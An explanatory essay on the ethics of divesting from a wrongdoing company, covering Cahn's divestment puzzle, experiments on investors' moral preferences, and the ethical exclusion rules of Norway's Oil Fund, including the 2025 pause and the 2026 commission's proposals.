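If the fund gives up its shares without payment, there is no buyer to entangle. But as Futility Closet's *The Divestiture Puzzle* (2011) explains, this passes the shares' value to the other shareholders and so increases their culpability. If a thousandth of the shares disappears, everyone else's holding becomes about 0.1% more valuable, so someone with $50,000 of shares gains about $50. If culpability is proportional to money, total culpability stays the same. But if the wrong is being an owner at all, giving up the shares doesn't entangle anyone new.

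Giving up the shares would cost the savers $10 million, which is far too much to pay to avoid involving a willing stranger. If the company is buying back its own shares and cancelling them, the trustee can sell to the company instead, so the fund gets its money and nobody new becomes an owner.

*Dr. David G. Dick Presents Research Paper* (Haskayne School of Business, 2019) describes two more solutions, from David Dick and Brent Odland. The company can clean its shares by ending the practices that tainted them, or the company can close, which destroys the shares. Both solve the puzzle in principle, but a small shareholder can't bring about either. She might instead look for a buyer who can reform the company. On Langtry's view, someone who is able and willing to stop the misconduct does nothing wrong by buying the shares, so selling to such a buyer wouldn't entangle them in anything immoral.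 But people who sell on an exchange don't choose their buyers.

#### Whom the puzzle troubles

The puzzle is most serious for someone who sells to get rid of taint, because the buyer may take it on. It is less serious for someone who sells to preserve her integrity, because a buyer who doesn't share her commitments isn't betraying anything. For someone who sells for expressive reasons, how serious it is depends largely on what the buyer knows. If he has never heard of the survey, his owning the shares doesn't express indifference to the town, although the trustee may have wronged him by not telling him.

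She also isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, though she may seem to be because she offers others something she thinks nobody should own. Offering shares for sale isn't a claim that it is fine to own them, just as buying them isn't a claim to approve of the company.

Cahn's puzzle does not arise for an investor who never bought the shares. If the trustee declines the bank's allotment, she sells nothing. The bank may offer the shares to the next bidder and he may accept, but those are their decisions, like the employer's decision to replace a worker who resigns. So she can accept every step of Cahn's argument and still refuse to buy. The puzzle even gives her an extra reason to refuse, because if she bought the shares, she might later have no innocent way to sell them.

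Cahn advises colleges not to own individual shares and to consider alternatives such as US government bonds and commodities. This avoids the puzzle about companies, but governments can also do wrong, so someone who objects to financing wrongdoers would have to ask the same questions about lending to governments.

### Five ties compared

The table compares five ties to the dam company for an investor who knows about the survey and has a commitment that conflicts with investing in the company. The strengths are rough judgements.

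| Tie | Does the company get the money? | Does the board act for the investor? | Taint | Integrity | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing to a new issue | Yes | Yes, if Langtry is right | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Buying from another holder | No | Yes, if Langtry is right | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong |
| Holding inherited shares | No | Yes, if Langtry is right | Disputed at first | Grows once the heir can sell | None at first, but keeping them may express indifference |
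| Holding through an index fund | Usually not | Only indirectly | Weak | Weak, unless the cause is central to the saver's life | Weak |
| Lending | Yes, if the loan is new | No | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if the lender ignores the danger |

A company that issues new shares usually explains what it wants the money for, so someone who buys them knowingly pays for a particular project. Her money funds that project even if another bidder would have bought the shares instead. Someone who buys existing shares from another investor doesn't fund the project, but she still chooses to become an owner and to profit if the company does well.

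Suppose a man inherits $50,000 of dam shares from his aunt. If Oshana is right that bad luck can taint people, he may be tainted as soon as he owns them, but he hasn't expressed anything. Once he learns about the survey and could easily sell, keeping the shares begins to look like a decision. Cahn's puzzle is especially difficult in his case because he never bought the shares. He could perhaps have refused the inheritance, but the shares might then have gone to his sister.

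Whether a saver should leave an index fund that holds the dam company depends largely on how easily she can. If her employer offers a similar fund without the company at no extra cost, her reasons to switch may be weak, but she has little reason to stay. Someone whose employer offers only one fund can still ask that fund to exclude the company.

Lending is harder to classify. A lender who receives 5% interest gets the same amount however much the managers save by cutting corners, so she has less reason than a shareholder to want corners cut. But if lawsuits could bankrupt the company, she too has a reason to hope that the survey stays hidden. She can't avoid the problem by lending only for something harmless, such as office repairs, because that frees the company's other money for the dam. An investor who sells her shares and buys newly issued bonds from the same company stops being an owner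 but starts supplying it with money.

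## What studies show about investors' motives

The trustee may have a good reason to refuse the dam shares even if no real investor has ever acted for such a reason. But perhaps people who avoid certain shares overestimate the difference they make, and would stop if they knew better. Researchers have studied this with questionnaires and experiments in which people spend real money. The results can't settle whether refusing is right, but they help show whether people care what they own even when they know their choice changes nothing.

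### What ethical investors say they want

Lewis and Mackenzie, in *Support for investor activism among U.K. ethical investors*, surveyed 1,146 people who had chosen ethical investments. Mildenberger reports from their work that 84% of ethical investors wanted to avoid harmful companies, 69% wanted their investments to be ethically clean, and 73% wanted to support companies with a positive impact on society. At least 57% must therefore have wanted both to avoid harmful companies and to support good ones.

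A wish for clean investments sounds like a wish to avoid taint. The 84% figure is harder to interpret, because a person may avoid a harmful company believing that this will hurt it. The investors also held ethical and "not so ethical" investments at the same time, as Lewis and Mackenzie report in *Morals, money, ethical investing and economic psychology*. Someone who thought that a single bad share tainted her would be unlikely to do this, so it looks more like a compromise between conscience and returns.

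### Paying for good that happens anyway

To separate these motives, researchers need a case in which the investor knows that her choice changes nothing. Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) created one in *The moral preferences of investors* by auctioning shares in invented companies to people recruited online. In the basic version, each participant started with $2, and the researchers set aside another $1 for a charity the participant picked. Participants then bid on three companies. One paid all its profit to shareholders, one gave part of its profit to the charity, and one took money from the charity and paid it to shareholders.

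After each bid, a spinning wheel set the price. Participants who had bid more than this price bought the share at that price, not at their bid, so it was in their interest to bid exactly what the share was worth to them. For some participants, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not they bought the share, while for others this happened only if they bought it. Of 1,047 people, 832 passed a required quiz on where the money went.

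Suppose a company earns $1 a share, gives 40 cents to the charity and pays a 60-cent dividend. If the charity gets its 40 cents anyway, a bidder who cares only about results should bid 60 cents, however generous she is, because anything above that goes to the researchers. Participants instead bid 37 cents more for every dollar a company gave away, so a 40-cent gift added about 15 cents to their bids. They seem not to have been fully attentive, since an extra dollar of dividends raised their bids by only 61 cents. Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that fully attentive bidders would have added 61 cents, rather than 37, for each dollar given to charity.

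The 37 cents rose to 55 when the charity's money depended on the purchase, a gap of 18 cents. If the true gap were zero, chance would produce one at least this large about 13% of the time. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that their participants cared about what they owned and hardly at all about their impact. The 37 cents is strong evidence that they cared about what they owned, because chance is very unlikely to explain it and concern for impact can't. The evidence that they hardly cared about impact is much weaker. Going by the reported standard errors, the true gap could be anything from about minus 5 cents to 41 cents. The measured gap was 22 cents among college graduates and 26 cents in a version with stakes five times as large. Neither was statistically significant at the usual level, but some concern for impact seems quite likely.

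Participants might also have mistaken a high bid for a gift, though the quiz was meant to rule this out. A bidder who wanted to help the charity could have bid only for the dividend and then donated her own money, but just 174 of the 718 people who had this option used it.

The bids in the experiment, which were around a dollar, don't show why people care about what they own. A participant might bid low for the company that takes from charity because she thinks owning it would taint her, because she has supported the charity for years, because it seems callous to profit from the charity's loss, or just because she finds owning it unpleasant.

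### Paying no more for ten times the benefit

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) asked experienced investors from a Dutch association that protects investors' interests to choose between two funds with the same past returns and risk. For each €1,000 in the sustainable fund, the researchers paid for projects that cut carbon dioxide emissions. They varied the fees to find how much more each investor would pay for the sustainable fund, and they made real €1,000 investments for ten participants drawn at random. One group of 97 investors saw a fund that saved half a ton of carbon dioxide, and another group of 99 saw one that saved five tons.

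Investors shown the half-ton fund would pay €42.49 extra on average, and those shown the five-ton fund would pay €48.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nearly all of them remembered the exact saving afterwards, and those who saw the five-ton fund agreed more strongly that it did something meaningful about climate change. Investors did offer more for larger financial gains. A separate group, offered a fund with better past returns, would pay €12.82 for an extra half a percentage point a year and €121.22 for an extra five points. Experience with impact investing didn't make investors much more sensitive to the size of the saving. A further 118 investors, most of them millionaires who had set out to do good with their money, would pay €48.38 for the half ton and €49.64 for the five tons.

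Investors responded a little more to the amount of carbon saved when they saw two sustainable funds side by side. They would then pay €31.09 for half a ton and €40.07 for five tons. Another group, who compared a twentieth of a ton with half a ton, would pay €28.01 and €36.89. Investors would therefore pay about €6 more for half a ton when it was the better of the two options. They also felt better about choosing the sustainable fund, however much carbon it saved, and those who felt this more strongly would pay more. Heeb and colleagues conclude that investors were paying mainly for a "warm glow", the pleasure of doing something good.

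This doesn't show that the investors would have paid for an investment that saved no carbon, because the researchers did fund the carbon savings. It also doesn't show that the investors were indifferent to the climate. Heeb and colleagues mention an older survey in which people would pay roughly the same to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The respondents presumably cared about birds but found it hard to put a price on a given number of them.

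### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The bids in the auction rose roughly in proportion to the companies' gifts, while the Dutch investors barely responded to a tenfold increase in carbon savings. Heeb and colleagues suggest that the difference in units explains this. A bidder can easily compare a 40-cent gift with the price of a share, but few people know what a ton of carbon dioxide is worth. The auction participants also bid on three companies in turn, which may have helped them compare the companies, just as seeing two funds side by side helped the Dutch investors.

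The two teams also use the word "consequentialist" differently. To Heeb and colleagues, it means someone who pays in proportion to the good an investment does, while to Bonnefon and colleagues it means someone who pays only for good that depends on her own choice. Heeb and colleagues therefore read an early version of the auction study as evidence that investors are consequentialists, and Bonnefon and colleagues read nearly the same result as evidence that they are not. A bidder who pays twice as much for a gift of 40 cents as for a gift of 20 cents, even though the charity gets the money anyway, is a consequentialist only in the first sense.

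Insensitivity to amounts is also a problem for the trustee's reasons based on taint and on what a purchase expresses. Those reasons should presumably get stronger as the wrong gets worse, since owning a dam company that endangers 5,000 people seems worse than owning one that endangers five. But the Dutch study varied a benefit, and people may respond differently to wrongs. In the auction, participants lowered their bids by 46 cents for every dollar that a company took from charity and raised them by only 28 cents for every dollar that it gave. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, people dislike owning a harmful company more than they like owning a beneficial one.

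### Mistaken beliefs about impact

Outside experiments, investors often don't know how little their choices change. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked 2,101 German private investors and 182 academic experts to imagine putting €10,000 into a green index fund for ten years. Of the investors, 76% agreed that this would make a relevant contribution to cutting global emissions, while 62% of the experts disagreed. The median investor thought the investment would offset 10% of an average person's emissions, compared with 2% for the median expert. The most common answer among experts was zero.

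The two groups apparently considered different questions. Investors mostly described what the companies in the fund do for the climate, while experts asked whether buying the shares changes what the companies do. An investor who buys shares in a company that makes excellent wind turbines may wrongly believe that her purchase helps it make more of them.

The researchers told some of the investors what the experts thought, then measured how much extra each would pay in fees for the green fund. Hearing the experts' view reduced the average from 61 to 47 basis points, so beliefs about impact explain part of what people would pay. Most investors still preferred the green fund, but the remaining 47 basis points shouldn't all be attributed to motives that don't depend on impact, because investors may not have fully believed the experts, and the experts' median answer wasn't zero anyway. The auction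 gives better evidence of such motives because its participants knew exactly what their purchase would change.

### What these motives do to markets

Investors who ignore their own impact may still have an effect together. Moisson (2024), in *Social Responsibility, Consequentialism and Public Policy*, models investors who put their savings into either "brown" plants, which pollute, or "green" ones, which don't. Each unit of a plant produces the same income, so if a green unit costs $1 and a brown one costs 95 cents, a dollar earns about 5% more in brown plants. An investor chooses green if

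harm she holds herself responsible for × how much she cares > extra return on brown

A direct consequentialist in the model holds herself responsible only for pollution that her own investment adds. If there are already so many plants that nobody would build another brown one at current prices, her money buys part of a plant that would run anyway. She therefore counts no harm from investing and would take any extra return that brown plants offered. Other investors like her would do the same, pushing up the price of brown plants until the extra return disappeared. In these conditions, divestment has no effect on pollution.

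Moisson compares the direct consequentialist with two other types of investor. One holds herself responsible for the average harm done by all investment in brown plants, including old ones. The other asks how much harm would follow if everyone invested as she does, which is close to Irvine's test. With investors of either type, divestment can matter in these conditions. Without government intervention, pollution is also lower when investors hold themselves responsible for the average harm than when they are direct consequentialists.

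The investors also disagree about reform. If each owner fully controls her plants and many plants already exist, a direct consequentialist should buy brown plants and clean them up, while the other two should always buy green ones. The assumption of full control fits a sole owner much better than a trustee with a thousandth of the votes.

The auction suggests that many real investors are not direct consequentialists, and Moisson does not claim that they are. Participants responded to what a company did even when their purchase had no effect on it, which is closer to sharing responsibility for the average. But the model doesn't give the trustee a new reason to refuse, because her own refusal still has almost no effect.

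A public refusal might have more effect. In *Voice Through Divestment*, Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) studied the fossil fuel divestment campaign Go Fossil Free. They found that when pledges to divest went viral, the share prices of all high carbon emitters fell, including those with no significant divestment. Sales by objectors therefore can't be the whole explanation. They argue that the campaign stigmatised these companies and made investors more worried about stranded assets, such as oil reserves that lose their value when laws or public attitudes change.

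This gives an investor a difference-making reason to announce her refusal if the announcement might spread. It doesn't give her an expressive reason, because that kind of reason doesn't depend on an audience. Becht and colleagues call divestment a statement of disapproval, but they value the statement for its influence and think selling the shares makes it more effective by matching actions to words.

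Attention to the pledges peaked at about the time investors began to demand a higher return from high emitters, and before governments and businesses promised to reach net-zero emissions. The campaign may have helped cause these changes, but growing concern about the climate could have caused all of them. Becht and colleagues add that the net-zero promises turned divestment from a moral statement into a way of managing risk.

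### Is the aversion evidence of a reason?

Many people would pay to own better companies, but that doesn't show they have a good reason to. Psychologists have found a related aversion outside markets. Bonnefon and colleagues cite studies by Tasimi, Crockett and others in which people were averse to money earned by harming others, directly or indirectly. The trustee may feel the same about dividends from the dam company and may take this feeling as a sign that the money really is tainted.

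A sceptic can argue that the trustee's aversion to the dividends may be a form of disgust. Many people would not drink from a glass that had once held a cockroach, even after it was sterilised. Disgust of this kind probably helps people avoid disease, but they feel it even when the contact is harmless. If "dirty" money sets off the same response, the trustee would feel averse to the dividends whether or not she had a moral reason to refuse them, so her aversion would be poor evidence that she has one.

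The experiments give this explanation only mixed support. If wrongdoing contaminates a share, a small theft from charity should put investors off almost as much as a large one, but bidders in the auction responded roughly in proportion to the amount. The Dutch investors' insensitivity to amounts looks more like a contamination response, but they reported feeling good about the sustainable fund, which is different from feeling disgusted by the other one.

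An investor can also check what her feeling responds to. Suppose a robber repays a $50 loan with a stolen banknote, and the lender swaps it at the bank for another $50 note. If the lender feels better after the swap, she was reacting to the note itself, since she still has $50 from the robbery. Similarly, if the trustee would feel better after swapping her dam shares for identical ones that a children's hospital used to own, the hidden survey can't be what bothers her.

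Even if disgust explains the aversion, that doesn't show the aversion is mistaken. A hiker may fear snakes because fear of them helped her distant ancestors survive, but her fear of the snake on the path is warranted only if it is venomous. The same goes for pleasant feelings. The Dutch investors may have chosen the sustainable fund for the warm glow, but the carbon savings were still a good reason to choose it.

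This reply shows only that the trustee's aversion could be fitting. Nobody can look up whether a share is tainted the way the hiker can look up the snake in a field guide. Much of the case for taint rests on judgements about when shame fits, such as that it fits the son of the man who ran a death camp. If a contamination response produces those judgements too, they can't provide an independent check.

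The debunking argument threatens the other reasons less. If the trustee refuses because the managers hid the survey and she won't treat the town's danger as a mere legal cost, someone who feels no aversion to the shares can still assess her reason. The same is true of a refusal based on integrity, if her commitment rests on more than the aversion. For example, a campaigner who opposes dams above towns because they can drown people can defend her commitment by pointing to that danger.

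## Acting on conscience with other people's money

Even if the trustee can defend her reasons to someone who feels no aversion to the dam shares, she would be acting on those reasons with other people's savings. Her refusal would do nothing for the town and might cost her savers $2 million. Whether she may ask them to bear that cost depends partly on whom she is trying to protect from moral taint: herself, the savers or the fund.

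### Whose hands?

If the trustee is concerned about her own involvement, she can abstain when the board votes on the shares, or resign. Either would protect her integrity, and she would bear most of the burden rather than the beneficiaries. Another trustee might then approve the purchase, but George also faced the prospect of someone else taking the laboratory job when he turned it down.

She might be thinking of the savers instead. Suppose 6,000 of the fund's 10,000 savers would hate to own any part of the dam company and the other 4,000 approve of the dam. If exclusion costs $2 million, each saver loses $200, so the 4,000 lose $800,000 in total. They gain no integrity in return, because they have no commitment against the dam. But buying the shares isn't neutral between the two groups either, because it gives the 6,000 an indirect stake in a company they object to.

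One solution is to let savers choose for themselves. In Firstlinks' *Sin stocks, divestment and the right to choose*, the finance professor David Gallagher compared avoiding "sin" stocks to smoking, which people may do if they understand the risks and don't harm others. Savers may similarly accept a lower return for the sake of their beliefs. This seems right about the savers' own money, but the objection to the dam company concerns people who aren't savers. Choice also does little for people in a fund's default option, because somebody still has to decide for them. The default option is usually the largest part of the fund and holds the least engaged members.

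The fund itself may also have a commitment that few of the people running it share. A cancer charity that owns tobacco shares is acting against its declared purpose, even if none of its trustees personally objects to tobacco. This helps with the case of the board on which only two of nine trustees had campaigned against dams. The charity's donors could also reasonably complain, since they gave their money to fight cancer.

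This argument applies only to funds whose purpose or declared commitments conflict with owning the shares. A charity that rescues flood victims would have this kind of reason to avoid the dam company. But a pension fund exists to pay pensions, and dam shares may serve that purpose as well as any others. Owning them would betray nothing unless the fund had declared some further commitment to its savers.

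### What trustees owe the savers

Trustees have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to use their power over other people's money loyally, carefully and for the purpose they were given it. The details vary between countries and kinds of fund. Australian pension funds have a "sole purpose test", which Firstlinks described in 2015 as requiring trustees to make every decision with a view to members' retirement benefits. On a strict reading, this test forbids a trustee from knowingly giving up $2 million to avoid association with the dam company.

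Trustees have more room to act on conscience when the cost is uncertain or very small. In 2014, the Australian National University announced that it would sell $16 million of shares in seven companies involved in fossil fuels, out of a fund of $1.1 billion. If those shares earned two percentage points a year more than their replacements, the fund would lose $320,000 a year, or about 0.03% of its value. If they earned less, the fund would gain. A trustee who has no good reason to expect either result takes nothing from the savers by letting an ethical objection decide.

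Trustees can also treat misconduct as a financial risk. When HESTA, a pension fund for the health industry, sold its shares in Transfield, it said the investment looked unsustainable because of the company's apparent involvement in morally suspect practices at detention centres. Lawsuits and lost contracts are real risks, so a trustee can give this reason sincerely. But a trustee who sells because of how a company treats detainees, and cites only the risk of lawsuits, satisfies the law by hiding the judgement she acted on. Calhoun would count that against her integrity.

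A fund's founders can avoid much of this difficulty by writing exclusions into its rules. Trustees who follow those rules are doing their job, and savers can read the rules before they join. This is harder to arrange for a fund that nobody can leave, such as a national fund whose owners include people who aren't born yet.

### Norway's reason for exclusion

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the Oil Fund, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad. It is worth $2.3 trillion and finances a quarter of the country's public spending, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. In *Corporate Complicity in Human Rights Violations* (2006), Kristin Halvorsen, then finance minister, described obligations to earn returns for future generations and to respect the fundamental rights of people affected by the companies the fund invests in. On this account, excluding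 some companies is part of the fund's purpose.

These rules go back to a committee chaired by Professor Hans Petter Graver. It presented its findings in June 2003, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007). The committee's report, NOU 2003:22, is available in English as the Norwegian government's *The Petroleum Fund*. The committee pointed out that many of the people for whom Norway manages the fund can't choose its manager, so it looked for an "overlapping consensus", meaning principles that people accept for different reasons. For example, a Christian and a utilitarian can agree that stealing is wrong without agreeing why.

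This standard was hard to meet. The committee decided against excluding arms makers in general because it thought too few Norwegians would support doing so, and its members disagreed about tobacco. But it thought most people would accept that the fund shouldn't take part in grossly unethical acts. Some Norwegians would disagree even with that, so the savers' problem remains, but a rule against profiting from torture imposes much less on them than a rule against profiting from dams.

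The Graver Committee recommended exclusion to avoid complicity in future wrongs, and it accepted that a person can be complicit without making a difference. Someone who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have opened it himself. The committee thought it unrealistic to expect that the fund's absence would cut a company's access to capital enough to force it to change, although bad publicity might have some influence. Voting and talking to managers seemed more promising ways to change companies. The committee also thought that punishing companies was not the fund's role.

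The committee thought that benefiting from a wrong isn't enough to make someone complicit. A robber's children aren't accomplices, though his crimes pay for their upbringing, and neither is a salesman who sells more burglar alarms when burglaries increase. The committee thought an investor in a company likely to commit gross wrongs was in a worse position, because she invests in order to profit from the company, has a lasting connection with it, and was free to put her money elsewhere.

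Each of these features can be innocent in other cases. The children have a lasting connection with the robber, and the salesman freely chose a trade that profits from burglary. The committee's argument depends on the combination of features, and it is most convincing when the company's profits come from the wrong itself, as with a maker of cluster bombs. The committee thought the argument applied to bonds as well as shares, so, unlike Langtry, it didn't need to claim that a company's board acts for the investor.

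The committee also saw that complicity could be defined too broadly. If the fund excluded every company that made a screw for a cluster bomb, almost everyone would count as contributing, and the objection to contributing would lose its force. The committee therefore proposed to exclude only the makers of key components. This is a workable limit, which defenders of taint have found hard to provide. But the committee defended it on the grounds that it kept the idea of complicity useful, and didn't explain why the maker of the screw is innocent.

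### How the test of "unacceptable risk" works

A fund can usually find out whether a company makes cluster bombs, but it is much harder to know whether one will use forced labour next year. The Norwegian government's (2004) guidelines therefore ruled out investments that carried an "unacceptable risk" that the fund would contribute to unethical acts.

This is the risk of taking part in a wrong, so the fund could keep its shares in a company that is hazardous but does nothing wrong.

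The Graver Committee described the judgement in roughly the following steps:

1. Decide whether the conduct would be grave enough. Murder, torture, forced labour, severe environmental damage and gross corruption are among the committee's examples.
2. Match the investigation to the gravity. The worse the possible wrong, the harder the fund should look, and the readier it should be to exclude a company as a precaution.
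3. Use the company's past conduct as evidence of what it will do next.
4. Consider whether the company is able and willing to stop, and whether the fund could persuade it to.

Suppose the fund owned shares in the dam company and learned about the hidden survey. If the managers had since published it and begun to strengthen the dam, the fund could keep its shares, however badly they had behaved before. If they were still hiding it, their past conduct would be strong evidence that the wrong would continue. The fund would still have to decide whether leaving 5,000 people unaware of the danger was as grave as the committee's examples. The committee gave no figure for how likely the wrong must be, so careful people could apply the test and disagree.

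The committee added that the fund can exclude a company without accusing it of anything or implying that investing in it is unethical. The fund may only be declining to accept the risk. This helps with Cahn's puzzle, which troubles people who sell shares they think nobody should own. The puzzle is a practical one for Norway because the rules have worked as a check on investments the fund has already made, as the Norwegian government explained in the mandate for a later review. But excluding a company without accusing it of anything also expresses rather little.

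### The pause of November 2025

Until 2025, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the board of Norges Bank, the central bank, usually followed its advice. In August 2025, the fund dropped Caterpillar, an American company, because of bulldozers the company had supplied to Israel. Investor.bg reported that leading US Republicans then called for visa restrictions on the fund's managers and punitive tariffs on Norway.

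On 4 November, Norway's parliament suspended exclusions on ethical grounds while a commission reviewed the rules. The pause allowed the fund to keep its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and other large technology companies, which it might otherwise have had to sell because of their links to the war in Gaza. In a report that July, the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese had criticised Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The ethics council, Etikkrådet, wrote in its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025*, that under the temporary rules it shared information about companies with the bank but no longer gave advice on excluding them. Reuters reported, in an article carried by MyJoyOnline, that the fund had made no ethical divestments during the pause.

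In *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was increasingly hard to determine what counts as contributing to a serious violation. A company that sells cloud computing to millions of customers, including an army, is a harder case than one that makes cluster bombs. He also told Reuters that the fund now depended heavily on a few companies, with ten making up over 20% of its share portfolio. If the fund sold all ten and they then earned two percentage points a year more than their replacements, the portfolio's annual return would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. Excluding a larger company costs more for people who never agreed to pay for it, even though the company's size doesn't make its conduct any better.

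The government denied that it was worried about upsetting the United States, but a Socialist Left member of parliament said that fear of President Trump had undoubtedly motivated the vote. If she was right, the vote looks like a failure of integrity, since Calhoun's examples include recanting a view under pressure. But part of the threat was tariffs, which would have hurt Norwegians who had no say in the Caterpillar decision. Someone who gives way to a threat to protect others isn't obviously a coward.

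### What the commission proposed

The commission submitted its report, NOU 2026:11, on 15 October 2026, according to the Norwegian government's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, led its nine members. *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, where one of the members teaches, summarises the main proposals.

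The commission would keep the ban on companies that make nuclear weapons but exempt those based in recognised nuclear states allied with Norway. This could let the fund buy shares in companies such as Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems again. The commission would keep the other product exclusions, including those for cluster bombs, tobacco and coal, according to Dnews' *Νορβηγία*.

Stoltenberg had already criticised the existing ban as inconsistent. Investor.bg's *Норвегия може би скоро ще позволи на държавния си фонд да инвестира* reports that he told parliament Norway thinks it acceptable to pay these companies large sums for weapons, but unethical to receive much smaller sums from them as returns. If the objection is to giving these companies money, he has a good point, because buying a frigate pays the manufacturer and buying its existing shares doesn't.

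The Graver Committee had considered a similar complaint about arms makers. It replied that a country may need weapons to defend itself, whereas it owns shares in foreign arms makers for profit. Liberman's condition about constrained choice supports this reply, since a country can buy frigates from only a few companies but can invest in thousands. But the reply assumes that there is something wrong with making the weapons. The commission pointed to the importance of NATO's nuclear deterrent. If Norway relies on that deterrent and thinks this is right, it is hard to see what grave wrong the fund would contribute to. People who think nuclear weapons are wrong whoever owns them will reject the exemption for the same reason they reject the deterrent.

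The change is a problem for the idea of an overlapping consensus. In 2003, the Graver Committee thought opposition to nuclear weapons was deeply rooted in Norwegian society, and it wanted rules that would suit generations whose views it couldn't know. Little more than twenty years later, a commission recommended the exemption.

The commission also proposed that the Council on Ethics keep assessing companies but stop recommending what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide that, and as a general rule it would try to influence a company before excluding it. The Graver Committee had wanted the fund's owner, represented by the finance ministry, to decide on ethical exclusions, because it didn't think this was the manager's responsibility. Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, reports that the commission would also let economic considerations override ethical ones.

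Trying persuasion first makes sense for someone who mainly wants companies to behave better. It fits less easily with a duty to avoid complicity, because the fund still owns the company during the talks. The Graver Committee warned that an investor who tries and fails to influence a company risks complicity in what the company does. A deadline would help, since without one the bank could talk to the dam company for ten years while the town remained uninformed.

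The head of the council, Brandtzæg, called the proposals a dramatic weakening of the fund's ethical compass, ABC Color reported on 28 October. He argued that the old model had made decisions consistent, thorough and open, and had helped keep politics out of them. The bank's board already had the final say, so the council would lose its role in recommending exclusions, not a veto. But the board had usually followed its recommendations, and anyone could see when it didn't. Brandtzæg said he would stay until the government decided and resign if it adopted the proposals. His resignation would be a refusal on grounds of conscience, but he would be giving up his own position rather than other people's money. The government expects to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

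### Why publish the reasons?

After the fund sold a company's shares, the council used to publish its full recommendation, based on months or years of investigation. Stoltenberg had said that this openness posed dilemmas, and campaigners feared that the commission would recommend ending it. According to NHH, the commission said that the names of excluded companies and the reasons for excluding them should remain public. But the council would no longer make recommendations, so the public might not get reasoning as detailed as before.

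Whether a fund publishes its reasons for selling matters little to taint. If owning Caterpillar shares tainted the fund, selling them ended that connection, even if nobody knew why it sold.

It matters much more to what an exclusion expresses. A person who quietly declines to buy shares knows her own reason. A fund that trades shares in thousands of companies sells for all sorts of reasons, and its staff may not agree on why a particular sale was right. A written reason settles what the institution's judgement was. An unpublished document could do that too but, like the trustee's secret refusal, it couldn't serve as a protest.

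The people whose money is at stake also have a claim to know the reasons. Suppose the trustees exclude the dam company, at a cost of $2 million, and refuse to explain why. The 4,000 savers who like the dam can't tell whether the trustees found a grave wrong or gave in to a campaign. If the trustees publish the survey and their argument, those savers may still disagree, but they can dispute the decision or ask for different trustees. Other investors might also use the information, and the residents would learn about the danger, but these reasons to publish depend on publication making a difference.

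Openness has drawbacks when the investor is a state. The Graver Committee could say that an exclusion accuses nobody, but a long published document about bulldozers in Gaza is likely to read like an accusation. Other governments may then treat the fund's decision as foreign policy. This is a reason to choose carefully which companies to exclude, but it seems a poor reason to hide the grounds, since people would still see the sale and guess at the motive.

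### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theology offers church investors a different working rule, one that doesn't depend on Catholic belief. It concerns cooperation with evil, meaning any help one person gives to another's wrongdoing. Cooperation is formal if the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, and formal cooperation is always wrong. It is material if she doesn't share the aim. Material cooperation may be permissible if her act isn't wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason for it.

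The reason for helping must be stronger when the wrong is more serious or the help is more closely connected with it. A locksmith who opens a door for a burglar under threat of a beating needs a much stronger excuse than the shopkeeper who sold the burglar his gloves. Theologians also ask whether the help would cause scandal, by which they mean leading other people into wrongdoing.

A trustee who buys dam shares and supports hiding the survey because that keeps the share price up cooperates formally, even if she owns only a tiny part of the company. Another trustee, who buys the same shares for the return and votes to publish the survey, cooperates at most materially, and her connection with the concealment is remote. If avoiding the company would cost her savers $2 million, that might be a good enough reason to own it, but her reason is weak if she could get the same return elsewhere. A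 saver in an index fund is even more remote from the concealment, and saving for old age is a serious reason to invest.

This gives a clearer reason than the idea of taint did for treating the trustee and the saver differently, and a clearer account of how the cost to savers can matter without making the objection to the company disappear. It also supplements the Norwegian test, which is mainly about the company's conduct and barely addresses why the fund wants the shares.

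However, the rule has a gap where this trustee most needs guidance. Cooperation means helping, so a strict theologian could say that buying existing shares isn't material cooperation, and that the rule gives an investor no reason to refuse. The Graver Committee's account of ownership fills this gap, but only for people who find it convincing. A fund's intention is also hard to identify when its trustees disagree. The minutes may record a vote to buy the shares for the return, although two trustees privately hoped the survey would stay hidden.

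### An endowment as a resource

Some institutions reject both kinds of rule. In 2014, the University of New South Wales decided to keep its shares in fossil fuel companies, and its vice-chancellor, Fred Hilmer, quoted Drew Faust, then president of Harvard. According to Firstlinks, Faust argued that an endowment "is a resource, not an instrument to impel social or political change". She thought that using it to pressure others could seriously endanger a university's independence.

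Faust's argument is a strong one against using an endowment to bring about change. But an investor who refuses because she doesn't want to take part in a wrong isn't trying to change anything. The Graver Committee agreed with Faust that exclusion was a poor way to bring about change, but still thought some investments were unacceptable. Calling money a resource doesn't rule out such refusals either, because people accept limits on how they get resources. A university that needed a cheap library wouldn't build it with forced labour, and nobody would call that refusal political.

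Her worry about independence is harder to answer. Once a university has excluded one company on moral grounds, campaigners will ask about the next, and people may take its silence about that company as approval. The Australian National University's sale caused a political storm although it involved only about 1.5% of the fund. Norway's experience with Caterpillar suggests the danger is greater for larger investors. A university could reduce the danger by excluding companies only for grave wrongs and settling the rules before any particular company comes up. An independent body could then apply them, as the Council on Ethics did, though that didn't prevent the dispute over Caterpillar.

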